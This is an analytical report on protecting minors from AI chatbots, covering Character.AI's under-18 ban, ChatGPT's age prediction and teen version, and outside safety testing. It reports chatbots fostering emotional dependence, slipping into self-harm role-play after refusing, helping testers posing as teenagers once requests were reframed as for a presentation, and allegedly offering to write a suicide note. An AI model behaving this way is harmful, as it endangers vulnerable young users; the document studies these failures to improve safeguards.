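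Several accounts suggest that losing a companion can hurt. One user had a panic attack when they found the site down, and another felt that their character had died after a model update. Users felt this distress even though they knew they were talking to software. One thought they could recreate a character on another service, but it would not feel like the same companion. This gives some reason to expect that the most attached teenagers will be less likely than others to move to another service and more likely to grieve.

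### Abrupt or gradual withdrawal

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed Character.AI's decision but feared that some teenagers might become suicidal if they lost their chatbots too quickly. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said they might feel as if their best friend had just died. After the cut-off was announced, one teenager wrote of crying "for days", according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Setzer became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later saw his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. His case and the Reddit posts make Halpern's worry plausible, though one case cannot show how often abrupt loss is dangerous.

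Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than an abrupt cutoff but wanted a slower process, with more effort to connect distressed teenagers to clinicians. Character.AI replied that it had announced the change widely, reduced the hours in stages and offered lists of mental health resources.

A slower withdrawal also has a drawback, because it gives minors more time with a product that the company has decided they should not use. Another month of chat could harm a teenager whose chatbot is encouraging her to hurt herself. No study seems to have compared fast and slow withdrawal from companion chatbots, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

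Giving every minor the same daily limit was probably a bigger problem than Character.AI's schedule of just under four weeks. A teenager who chatted for six hours a day lost two-thirds of that time on the first day, while one who chatted for 20 minutes would have noticed nothing at first. The change was most abrupt for the heaviest users, who were probably the most attached. A limit based on each person's previous use would have been gentler on them. New users needed no transition, and sexual role-play could have stopped at once for everyone under 18.

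### Whether 18 is the right age

Character.AI set a minimum age of 18 for all open-ended chat. In June 2026, the British government announced the same minimum age, but only for chatbots that simulate romantic or sexual relationships. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, published by Oxford's Uehiro centre for practical ethics, call this a reasonable step but ask what evidence supports that age. A 17-year-old in Britain can legally have sex with another person, but under the plan could not role-play a romance with a chatbot. Reinecke and colleagues know of no conclusive evidence that the chatbot is riskier.

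Reinecke and colleagues also worked with a group of 16- to 24-year-olds, who thought AI romance was unlikely in their own lives or their friends'. The group worried more about relying on AI for emotional support and trusting answers that merely sound expert. An age limit on romantic chatbots would not address either problem. The researchers would prefer to restrict humanlike and engagement-maximising features for under-16s, whether or not the chatbot is romantic.

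The request for evidence is fair, and it applies even more to Character.AI, whose limit also covered friendship and advice. But the comparison with sex is weaker than it looks, because the age of consent governs what two people may do together, while a companion chatbot is a commercial product whose maker may profit from keeping a teenager talking. Britain also sets a minimum age of 18 for pornography. The young people in the Oxford group were all 16 or over, so their views are limited evidence about 13-year-olds.

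Any fixed age limit will be wrong for some people. Waiting for proof that 18 is better than 17 would probably mean having no limit, because that proof requires comparing people under different rules, as research on the American drinking age did. It is better to explain why the limit was set at a particular age, then collect data that could justify changing it. Hinduja and Patchin found that 13-year-olds reported most chatbot harms more often than older teenagers did, which supports loosening limits in stages, as with driving licences. Someone who thinks open-ended companionship is harmful at any age would also object to staged limits. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports critics' concern that adults are also vulnerable and that an age limit does not change the incentives behind the design.

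### Bankruptcy and minors' data

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré reports that the bankruptcy documents show large legal fees and running costs that the company's income did not cover. The company had struggled to make a profit long before it excluded minors, and there is no good evidence that the exclusion caused the bankruptcy.

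In early December, a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running and receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

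This protects minors only if Character.AI knows which users are minors. If its age model classified a 15-year-old as an adult, her conversations could go to the buyer along with those of adults. Teenagers it classified correctly may lose the old chats they could still read, which for some would be a second loss after the removal of open-ended chat.

The buyer would also get the AI models. Character.AI's documentation says it trains them on users' conversations, according to Jones, so deleting a teenager's chats would not necessarily remove what a model had learned from them. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have challenged the sale (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*) and asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and any models trained on it. In a 2022 precedent involving a weight-loss app, WW International and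 its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with data from children under 13.

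## ChatGPT's age prediction and its separate version for teenagers

Character.AI used its age model to bar minors from open-ended chat. OpenAI instead lets anyone aged 13 or over use ChatGPT and uses a similar model to decide which version they get. This approach depends on both the age prediction and the teenage version working well. The evidence on both is mostly discouraging, but headlines have overstated its strength.

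### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

OpenAI began predicting ages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teenage version. For people who say they are adults, a model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, their patterns of use and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about.

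These signals are only indirect evidence of age. A 14-year-old who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon, and never during lessons, looks like a schoolchild, but she may look much like an unhappy adult when she writes at one in the morning about how badly things are going.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. Predictions can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teenage one. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime.

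Adults can appeal through Persona, the company that also checked documents for Character.AI. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Once it confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI stops predicting that account's age. This spares adults from repeated checks, but if a 17-year-old's selfie passes for an adult's, OpenAI will not predict the account's age again, even if later conversations suggest that the user is a minor. A challenge age like the one on British pornography sites would reduce this risk, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Persona applies one.

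### The under-18 principles and ChatGPT for Teens

The rules for the teenage version come from a section of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. From January, OpenAI reduced graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and content promoting dangerous challenges or extreme dieting for users its age-prediction system judged to be under 18. It also restricted sexual, romantic and violent role-play.

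In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and updated its under-18 principles to cover attachment as well as content. In OpenAI's summary, the new standard bans ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. The full text, quoted in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, is more specific. ChatGPT should not present itself as a minor's friend on its own initiative or suggest that it has a body. It should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the scene is not graphic, or help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

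ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for an account, not a separate app or a separately trained model. Some of these protect the teenager without any action on her part, such as a content filter she cannot switch off. Others are only suggestions, such as break reminders, a warning before she uploads a sensitive image, and homework reminders that steer her towards Study Mode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks.

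### What outside testers found

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute supported the idea of a separate version for minors in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, published at the launch, but withheld judgement on OpenAI's version until it had tested it. In October the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the problems were fixed.

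The institute had tested teenage accounts in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis referral. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds.

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
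|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

Results for individual topics differed widely from the averages. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% after it for depression, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. Replies were about half as long as before but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one. The institute's clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive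 eating.

A missing hotline number does not always mean a reply has failed, because persuading a girl to wake her mother may do more good than giving her a phone number. The loss of questions is harder to defend, because a clinician who hears that a teenager is in danger asks whether she is safe now and uses the answer to decide what to do next.

The figures also can't show that the new version caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. It could have tested this by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods. If hotlines had also become less common in replies to adults, a change to the model would be the more likely cause.

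That comparison would also have helped answer a more important question: how much safer the teenage version is than the adult one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version did not act very differently from the previous one. But the accounts in the earlier tests already had protections for teenagers, so Torney's finding suggests that the August launch added little. It does not show that teenagers get much the same chatbot as adults, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have measured the difference in safety between the two versions.

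The new rules on attachment had little visible effect. The institute ran another 168 prompts, about friendship, crushes and everyday life, on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies changed little after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

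Some of the institute's standards are strict. It objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" because they imply feelings, though many parents would be happy for a distressed child to read them. The reply about not having to stop is different, because OpenAI wrote the new rules to prevent that kind of encouragement.

ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch, but indirect prompts drew it into role-play more easily. When asked whether it was cheating on the user, it answered as if it were the user's partner. It also declined to act out a scene in which a character threatened to harm herself, then began the scene in the next sentence.

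The optional features did little. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two break reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in a three-hour session spread over several chats. With Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of 80 trials, but ChatGPT did the homework in all of them, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch. Parents got no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, although some had been linked for less than the three hours that OpenAI says alerts require.

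The institute bases its ratings on the worst harms it finds and how likely they are, not on average performance. According to its summary page, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, it also receives money from AI companies, including some whose products it evaluates. That could bias its ratings in either direction, depending on which companies pay. Its findings are good evidence that OpenAI oversold the new version to parents, but much weaker evidence for keeping teenagers off ChatGPT, because this assessment did not compare it with the chatbots they would probably use instead.

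### How often the age prediction is wrong

OpenAI does not appear to have published error rates for its age model. The best available figure comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the model mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at roughly 100 million, so this error rate would place about 12 million of them in the adult version. The 12% figure dates from early 2026, and OpenAI has said it is still improving the model.

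It is unclear which minors the 12% describes. Teenagers who give their real age are easy to identify as minors. If 60 of every 100 minors did so, and the 12% were a share of all 100, the 12 whom the system misses would all be among the 40 who lied. It would then miss 30% of the teenagers age prediction is meant to catch.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers had worse results. They opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as young teenagers might, writing about puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. After seven days, more than 160 chats and about 1,000 prompts, ChatGPT had not moved any of the accounts to the teenage version.

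If the system missed only 12% of minors who pose as adults, it would miss three independent accounts in a row less than 0.2% of the time. These accounts were not independent, though, because the same team ran them in the same way. A week may also be too short for a model that relies partly on an account's history. But OpenAI promises the safer version when information is incomplete, as it clearly is for a week-old account, and a stated age of 19 still seems to have been enough to get the adult version.

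ChatGPT also mistakes some adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in the teenage version saw the appeal process as an invasion of privacy. Nobody seems to have published a rate for this error, but a hypothetical rate shows why it matters.

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age model misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

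| | Gets the teenage version | Gets the adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 88,000 of the 133,000 flagged users are minors, or about two in three. The model is right about 95% of adults, but there are nine times as many adults as minors, so a small error rate among them produces a large number of mistakes. If p is the share of users who are minors, m the share of minors the model misses and f the share of adults it flags, then

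share of flagged users who are minors = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The company can trade one error for the other by changing the threshold at which the model flags someone as a minor. Suppose a lower threshold misses 6% of minors and flags 10% of adults. It would move another 6,000 minors and 45,000 adults into the teenage version. The change is worthwhile if missing a minor is more than 7.5 times as bad as flagging an adult.

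Wrongly treating some adults as minors is probably acceptable for ChatGPT, because an adult in the teenage version can still do most things and can appeal. At Character.AI, a wrongly flagged adult lost open-ended chat altogether. A company that uses age prediction to choose a version can therefore be more cautious than one that uses it to exclude people, which means it will miss fewer minors.

Even the cautious setting leaves 6,000 minors in the adult version. Unless a parent has set up controls, their only protection is how that version behaves.

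### The postponed adult mode

Mistaking a minor for an adult would have more serious consequences if OpenAI made the adult version more permissive. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. The company's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Council members worried about emotional dependence, and staff worried that the age model would give minors access.

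OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult content feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder reports that the company still intended to release it. The feature had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

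In the model of net harm, a teenage version that halves the harm and reaches 88% of minors removes 44% of it. If a new adult mode then doubled the harm to the 12% of minors whom the age model missed, the overall reduction would shrink to 32%, even though the teenage version and the age model worked as well as before.

OpenAI could avoid most of this by requiring proof of age only for the adult mode. It would then open erotic chat only to people who had proved they were adults, instead of to everyone the model had not flagged as a minor. Adults who did not want the feature would not have to prove their age.

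### Chatbots that recognise a child and do nothing

Other chatbots besides ChatGPT have also carried on as normal after a user said they were a child. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026 to see whether they could work out a user's age from conversation alone, and whether they would act on it.

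The researchers wrote prompts for invented children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match each age. Some prompts stated the child's age, birthday or school year. Others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning Peppa Pig or asking for a fact about the Earth for a science project. A program typed the prompts into the chatbots' ordinary websites, asked each chatbot to guess the user's age, and recorded whether it blocked the user. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments, with 4,890 exchanges in all.

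When the prompts stated an age directly, the chatbots' estimates were 93% to 99% accurate. When the prompts only hinted at age, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% over the conversation. None of the chatbots blocked a user they had identified as a child, though all five companies barred children under 13, except that Google allowed them on accounts supervised by a parent. Some chatbots denied that the user was a child while replying in childish language.

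The study has some limits. Adults wrote the prompts, and most of the testing came before OpenAI introduced age prediction. A company might also act on an account days later, which a short experiment would miss. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw the same thing in September 2026, when ChatGPT correctly gave a user's age as 13 and left the account in the adult version.

In both cases the model that writes the replies had the information, but the system that controls the account did not use it. Making the account system use this information would probably be easier than training a better age model. However, a company might hesitate because the main US law on children's online privacy applies to general services when they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A company that acts on what children say may find it harder to claim that it did not know their age.

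A company could not assume that every statement of age is true, though. "I am nine" may be a line in a story, or a parent may be typing for a child. The company could reasonably start by switching on the teenage version and offering an appeal, which would inconvenience a novelist much less than losing the account.

### Detecting minors from dialogue and speech

Most teenagers posing as adults will not state their age, so researchers are also trying to improve detection from hints. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around an existing language model. The system must quote evidence from the conversation for its judgement and check whom each clue describes. It should not classify a mother who mentions her son's exam, or a man who recalls his own schooldays, as a minor.

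In a test on 1,665 Chinese dialogues in which nobody stated an age, the system's F1 score for minors was 6.37 percentage points higher than that achieved by simply asking the same kind of model. The F1 score combines the share of minors that a system catches with the share of flagged people who are minors.

The gain is useful but may not carry over to real products. The test used computer-generated dialogues, and half of the speakers were minors. A detector that caught 88% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged someone in that test, but only about 66% of the time in a product where a tenth of users are minors. The system also treats the speaker as an adult when the evidence is insufficient, which is a sensible way to avoid mistaking adults for minors but the opposite of OpenAI's stated default.

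Young children often talk to AI instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested several AI models on recordings of 278 American children, all under 13. Depending on the model and the recording, 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers classified the speaker as over 13. Some of these models were already old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may do better.

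An age check can easily break without anyone noticing. In one case, a software library garbled the recordings before they reached the model. The model reported no problem and confidently described a group of children with an average age of seven as having mature adult voices, putting their average age at 37. In another case, OpenAI replaced a model during the study, and the new model refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or over 18. In 3.2% of paired answers, a model also contradicted itself by classifying the same speaker as over 18 but not over 13.

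A product needs a rule for cases where the model gives no answer. In one test, a model's error rate was 42.5% when only its actual answers were counted. The rate would fall to 14.7% if the product treated every non-answer as a child, and rise to 80.1% if it treated every non-answer as an adult. A published error rate therefore means little unless the company also explains how it counted non-answers.

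Any age check is weaker if people can retry it. One model wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers to noisy recordings, but when researchers asked about each child 27 times, it made this mistake at least once for 68% of them. Requiring the answers to two different questions to agree cut the error rate below 3% in most tests, although some children could still get through by repeating the check.

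ChatGPT's age model uses account signals rather than voices, so these error rates do not apply to it, but it could also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI could guard against this by regularly running test accounts with known ages through the whole system, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute did from outside.

### The privacy cost of checking everyone

A company cannot find the minors among its users without examining the adults too. In the invented example, verifying everyone's age would require 900,000 adults to show their face or a document. With age prediction, at most the 45,000 adults wrongly flagged as minors would have to do so, but the company would have to analyse when all million users are active and what they talk about. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so searching their conversations for clues about age is sensitive, even if the company already stores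 them for other reasons.

An adult who objects to the analysis can stop it by verifying their age through Persona, if their account is eligible, but this is also intrusive because it requires a selfie or identity document. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Even that is more than OpenAI needs, since knowing whether the user is over 18 would be enough to choose the version.

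Lueks and colleagues explain that the EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to process extra personal data to establish a user's age, but the European Commission's guidelines encourage effective age checks for risky services. Where several methods work about equally well, a company must choose the least intrusive. A company that checks ages may also need a parent's consent to handle a young child's data, but it does not know that the user is a child until it has checked.

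Engineers can design age checks to reveal less about the user. Software on the user's own phone can estimate age from a face and send the service only the result. Age tokens go further by letting a user prove their age once, after which the device gives each service a flag such as "under 13" or "over 18", without a name or birth date. Lueks and colleagues see European data protection law as pushing companies towards such designs and away from central databases of identity documents.

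Tokens would suit ChatGPT because the choice of version depends only on whether the user is an adult. OpenAI could also avoid analysing most adults' conversations for signs of youth. But a token describes the person who proved their age, who may not be the person typing. A 12-year-old who borrows her father's tablet would be treated as an adult because his token is valid.

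## Changing how chatbots respond to every user

Safeguards that apply to every user also cover the minors whom ChatGPT's age model misses. Chatbots now respond much better when a teenager says outright that she wants to die, but they still often fail when she only hints at it or argues with the answer. Nobody has measured whether the better replies prevent injuries.

### How developers change a chatbot's behaviour

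A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, some of it cruel or dangerous. Its developer then trains it on preferred replies. Clinicians or other experts write good answers to difficult messages, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model writes several replies to the same message, and raters choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to give every reply a score. If replies A and B have scores a and b, the usual formula is

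chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

so a lead of two points means that raters would choose A about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, until its replies earn higher scores.

This method teaches a chatbot to give whatever replies the raters reward, including replies they reward by mistake. People tend to like warm, agreeable replies, so a chatbot trained this way may agree with a despairing teenager when it should not. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which chatbots judged possible replies to suicidal statements and consistently overrated the warm ones, even when suicide experts considered them inappropriate.

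Developers also write principles for how the model should behave, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec. A model can grade replies against these principles, which lets a company train on far more conversations than people could read. For sensitive subjects, OpenAI adds detailed guides that describe good and bad replies.

A classifier is a program that runs alongside the chatbot, reads each message or reply, and flags the worrying ones. The company can then block the reply, show a crisis number or pass the conversation to a more careful model. ChatGPT began switching models this way in September 2025, one message at a time, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, reproduced in Willison (2025).

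As with ChatGPT's alerts to parents, most flags will be false alarms, because real danger is rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. False alarms would be unacceptable if every flag brought the police, but they do little harm if a flag only switches the conversation to a more careful model.

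The developer can also change the product around the model, including its memory, the length of sessions and how human the chatbot seems. Memory lets a chatbot bring up what a teenager confided last week, which can deepen her attachment, but memory can also reveal danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. For session length, the experiments on social media suggest that firm defaults work better than reminders. The developer can also stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings or playing a romantic partner.

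### What failed in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with him and drew him away from the people who could have supported him, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

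According to the family's lawyers, he had a few dozen chats a day in January, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. They say that in April he had 300 a day, and 17% contained it. By those figures, the chats containing self-harm language rose from less than one a day to about 50. The lawyers also say that in his last hours, ChatGPT offered to write a suicide note.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's suicide and says that ChatGPT encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. The news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* adds that, according to OpenAI, he got round its safety features and had been depressed and suicidal before he used ChatGPT. The report's title states as fact the family's allegation that ChatGPT helped plan the suicide. Both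 sides could be partly right, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still carry on with a conversation it should have changed.

After the family sued, OpenAI conceded to Gizmodo that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". This is probably because a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. When a first message mentions suicide, there is little earlier text to weaken the training's effect. After hundreds of messages, the conversation has a pattern of intimacy and agreement, which the next reply tends to continue.

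If OpenAI's systems did track his decline, better detection would not have been enough, because a person or system also had to act on the warning. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, explains that human reviewers looked at conversations about harming others and could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

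Enforcing ChatGPT's minimum age of 13 would not have kept him off it, because he was 16. His parents want the court to order age verification, parental controls and better safety measures, according to Tech Policy Press. Verifying his age could have helped only if OpenAI had then given him a safer version or told his parents.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's answers and rating their safety. OpenAI then published three kinds of measurement.

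| Subject | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies judged by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Automated test score, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50%, then 97% |

The first column is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rate. If 20% of replies fell short before, a 65% reduction leaves 7%, but if 2% did, it leaves 0.7%. The figures also cover only the conversations that OpenAI's software identified as relevant, so if it missed a teenager's hints, her conversation is in neither the "before" nor the "after" figure.

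The automated scores in the last column, the most impressive in the table, probably exaggerate the change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading, and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would do better on such a test. The improvement was smaller on two self-harm tests that OpenAI had before the update. Unsafe replies fell by a little under half on both, from 12.6% to 6.7% when users expressed an intent to harm themselves and from 19.5% to 11.0% when they asked for instructions.

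The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence, although they also come from difficult cases and OpenAI recruited the clinicians. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins. Together, the figures suggest that the new model gave perhaps half as many bad replies in hard cases. OpenAI did not report separate results for minors.

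### Newer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has since worked on long conversations, and in May 2026 it reported that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Again, OpenAI gave no starting rate, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

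OpenAI built its rules for under-18s into the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's under-18 tests, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. But OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, so they do not show how Astra responds to a teenager it misidentifies as an adult.

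Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on mental health. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the system prompt helped again. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic.

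Changing a chatbot's instructions is quick, but the change affects only products that use those instructions. Anthropic put its fix into its own Claude app. A company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model has to write its own instructions, and may not include a similar fix.

### Why better test results may not mean less harm

A chatbot's reply can affect a teenager's safety only through what she does next, which tests don't measure. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found no study that tracked what happened to young chatbot users over time. Many tests count a reply as a success if it gives a crisis number. But in interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had recommended, and some found the recommendation distressing.

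The bad replies that remain may also be the most harmful. For example, long, intense chats might account for 20% of bad replies but 80% of the harm, with short chats accounting for the rest. A change that removed 75% of the bad replies in short chats and 10% of those in long ones would then cut bad replies by 62%, but harm by only 23%. The efficacy, e, in the model of net harm is the reduction in harm, but companies report something closer to the reduction in bad replies.

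Counting bad replies could also underestimate how much harm an update prevents if the update mainly removes the most dangerous ones, such as instructions for self-harm.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, recommends that researchers examine whether tests measure protection from harm or only how one component performs. One way to find out, proposed in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, is to ask high-risk teenagers a few short questions several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to, then compare the answers with their chatbot conversations. Companies could introduce updates in stages to provide a comparison group.

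### Tests by adults posing as teenagers

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) describes 75 conversations in which one researcher posed as a teenager. The researcher presented each of 25 chatbots with three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

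| Share of conversations | 10 general assistants | 15 companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The sample is small, and three conversations with the same chatbot are not independent. Brewster told Science News that his team had not compared the chatbots with real clinicians, so it is hard to say how good the advice was overall. Still, the gap between the two kinds of chatbot is too large to dismiss.

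It also gives a rough idea of how dangerous it could be if age gates pushed minors from general assistants to companion chatbots. Companion chatbots responded inappropriately in 77.8% of conversations, compared with 16.7% for general assistants. If harm were proportional to inappropriate replies, a companion chatbot would be about 4.7 times as risky as a general assistant for a teenager in crisis. Blocking minors from general assistants would then do more harm than good if more than about 21% of them moved to companion chatbots. The chatbots date from the first half of 2025, so the ratio may be different today.

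General assistants have trouble with less obvious distress. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford University assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage test accounts where they could. They sent thousands of messages, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. The chatbots responded better to short messages that explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes "missed breadcrumbs", signs of a crisis that the chatbots overlooked, often because they settled on a physical explanation or followed a side issue.

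In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a chatbot gave an invented 13-year-old harmful replies 44% of the time. When it refused, the testers said the question was for a presentation or a friend, and in many cases it then answered. In a 2026 test, the centre's researchers posed as teenagers planning violent attacks, and eight of ten chatbots helped them (IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*). The centre found the other two somewhat encouraging because they suggest that effective safeguards already exist.

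AI replies also reach children who never open a chatbot. Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches on Google's AI search features, using accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. The features failed all five of the group's tests for severe harm, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

### Youth-safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to compare models. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that began with 344 real chatbot conversations shared by 15 young Americans, 11 of them aged 13 to 17. The researchers divided these into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled the risks in each. They then added computer-generated conversations to cover rarer risks, which brought the total to 12,449 exchanges.

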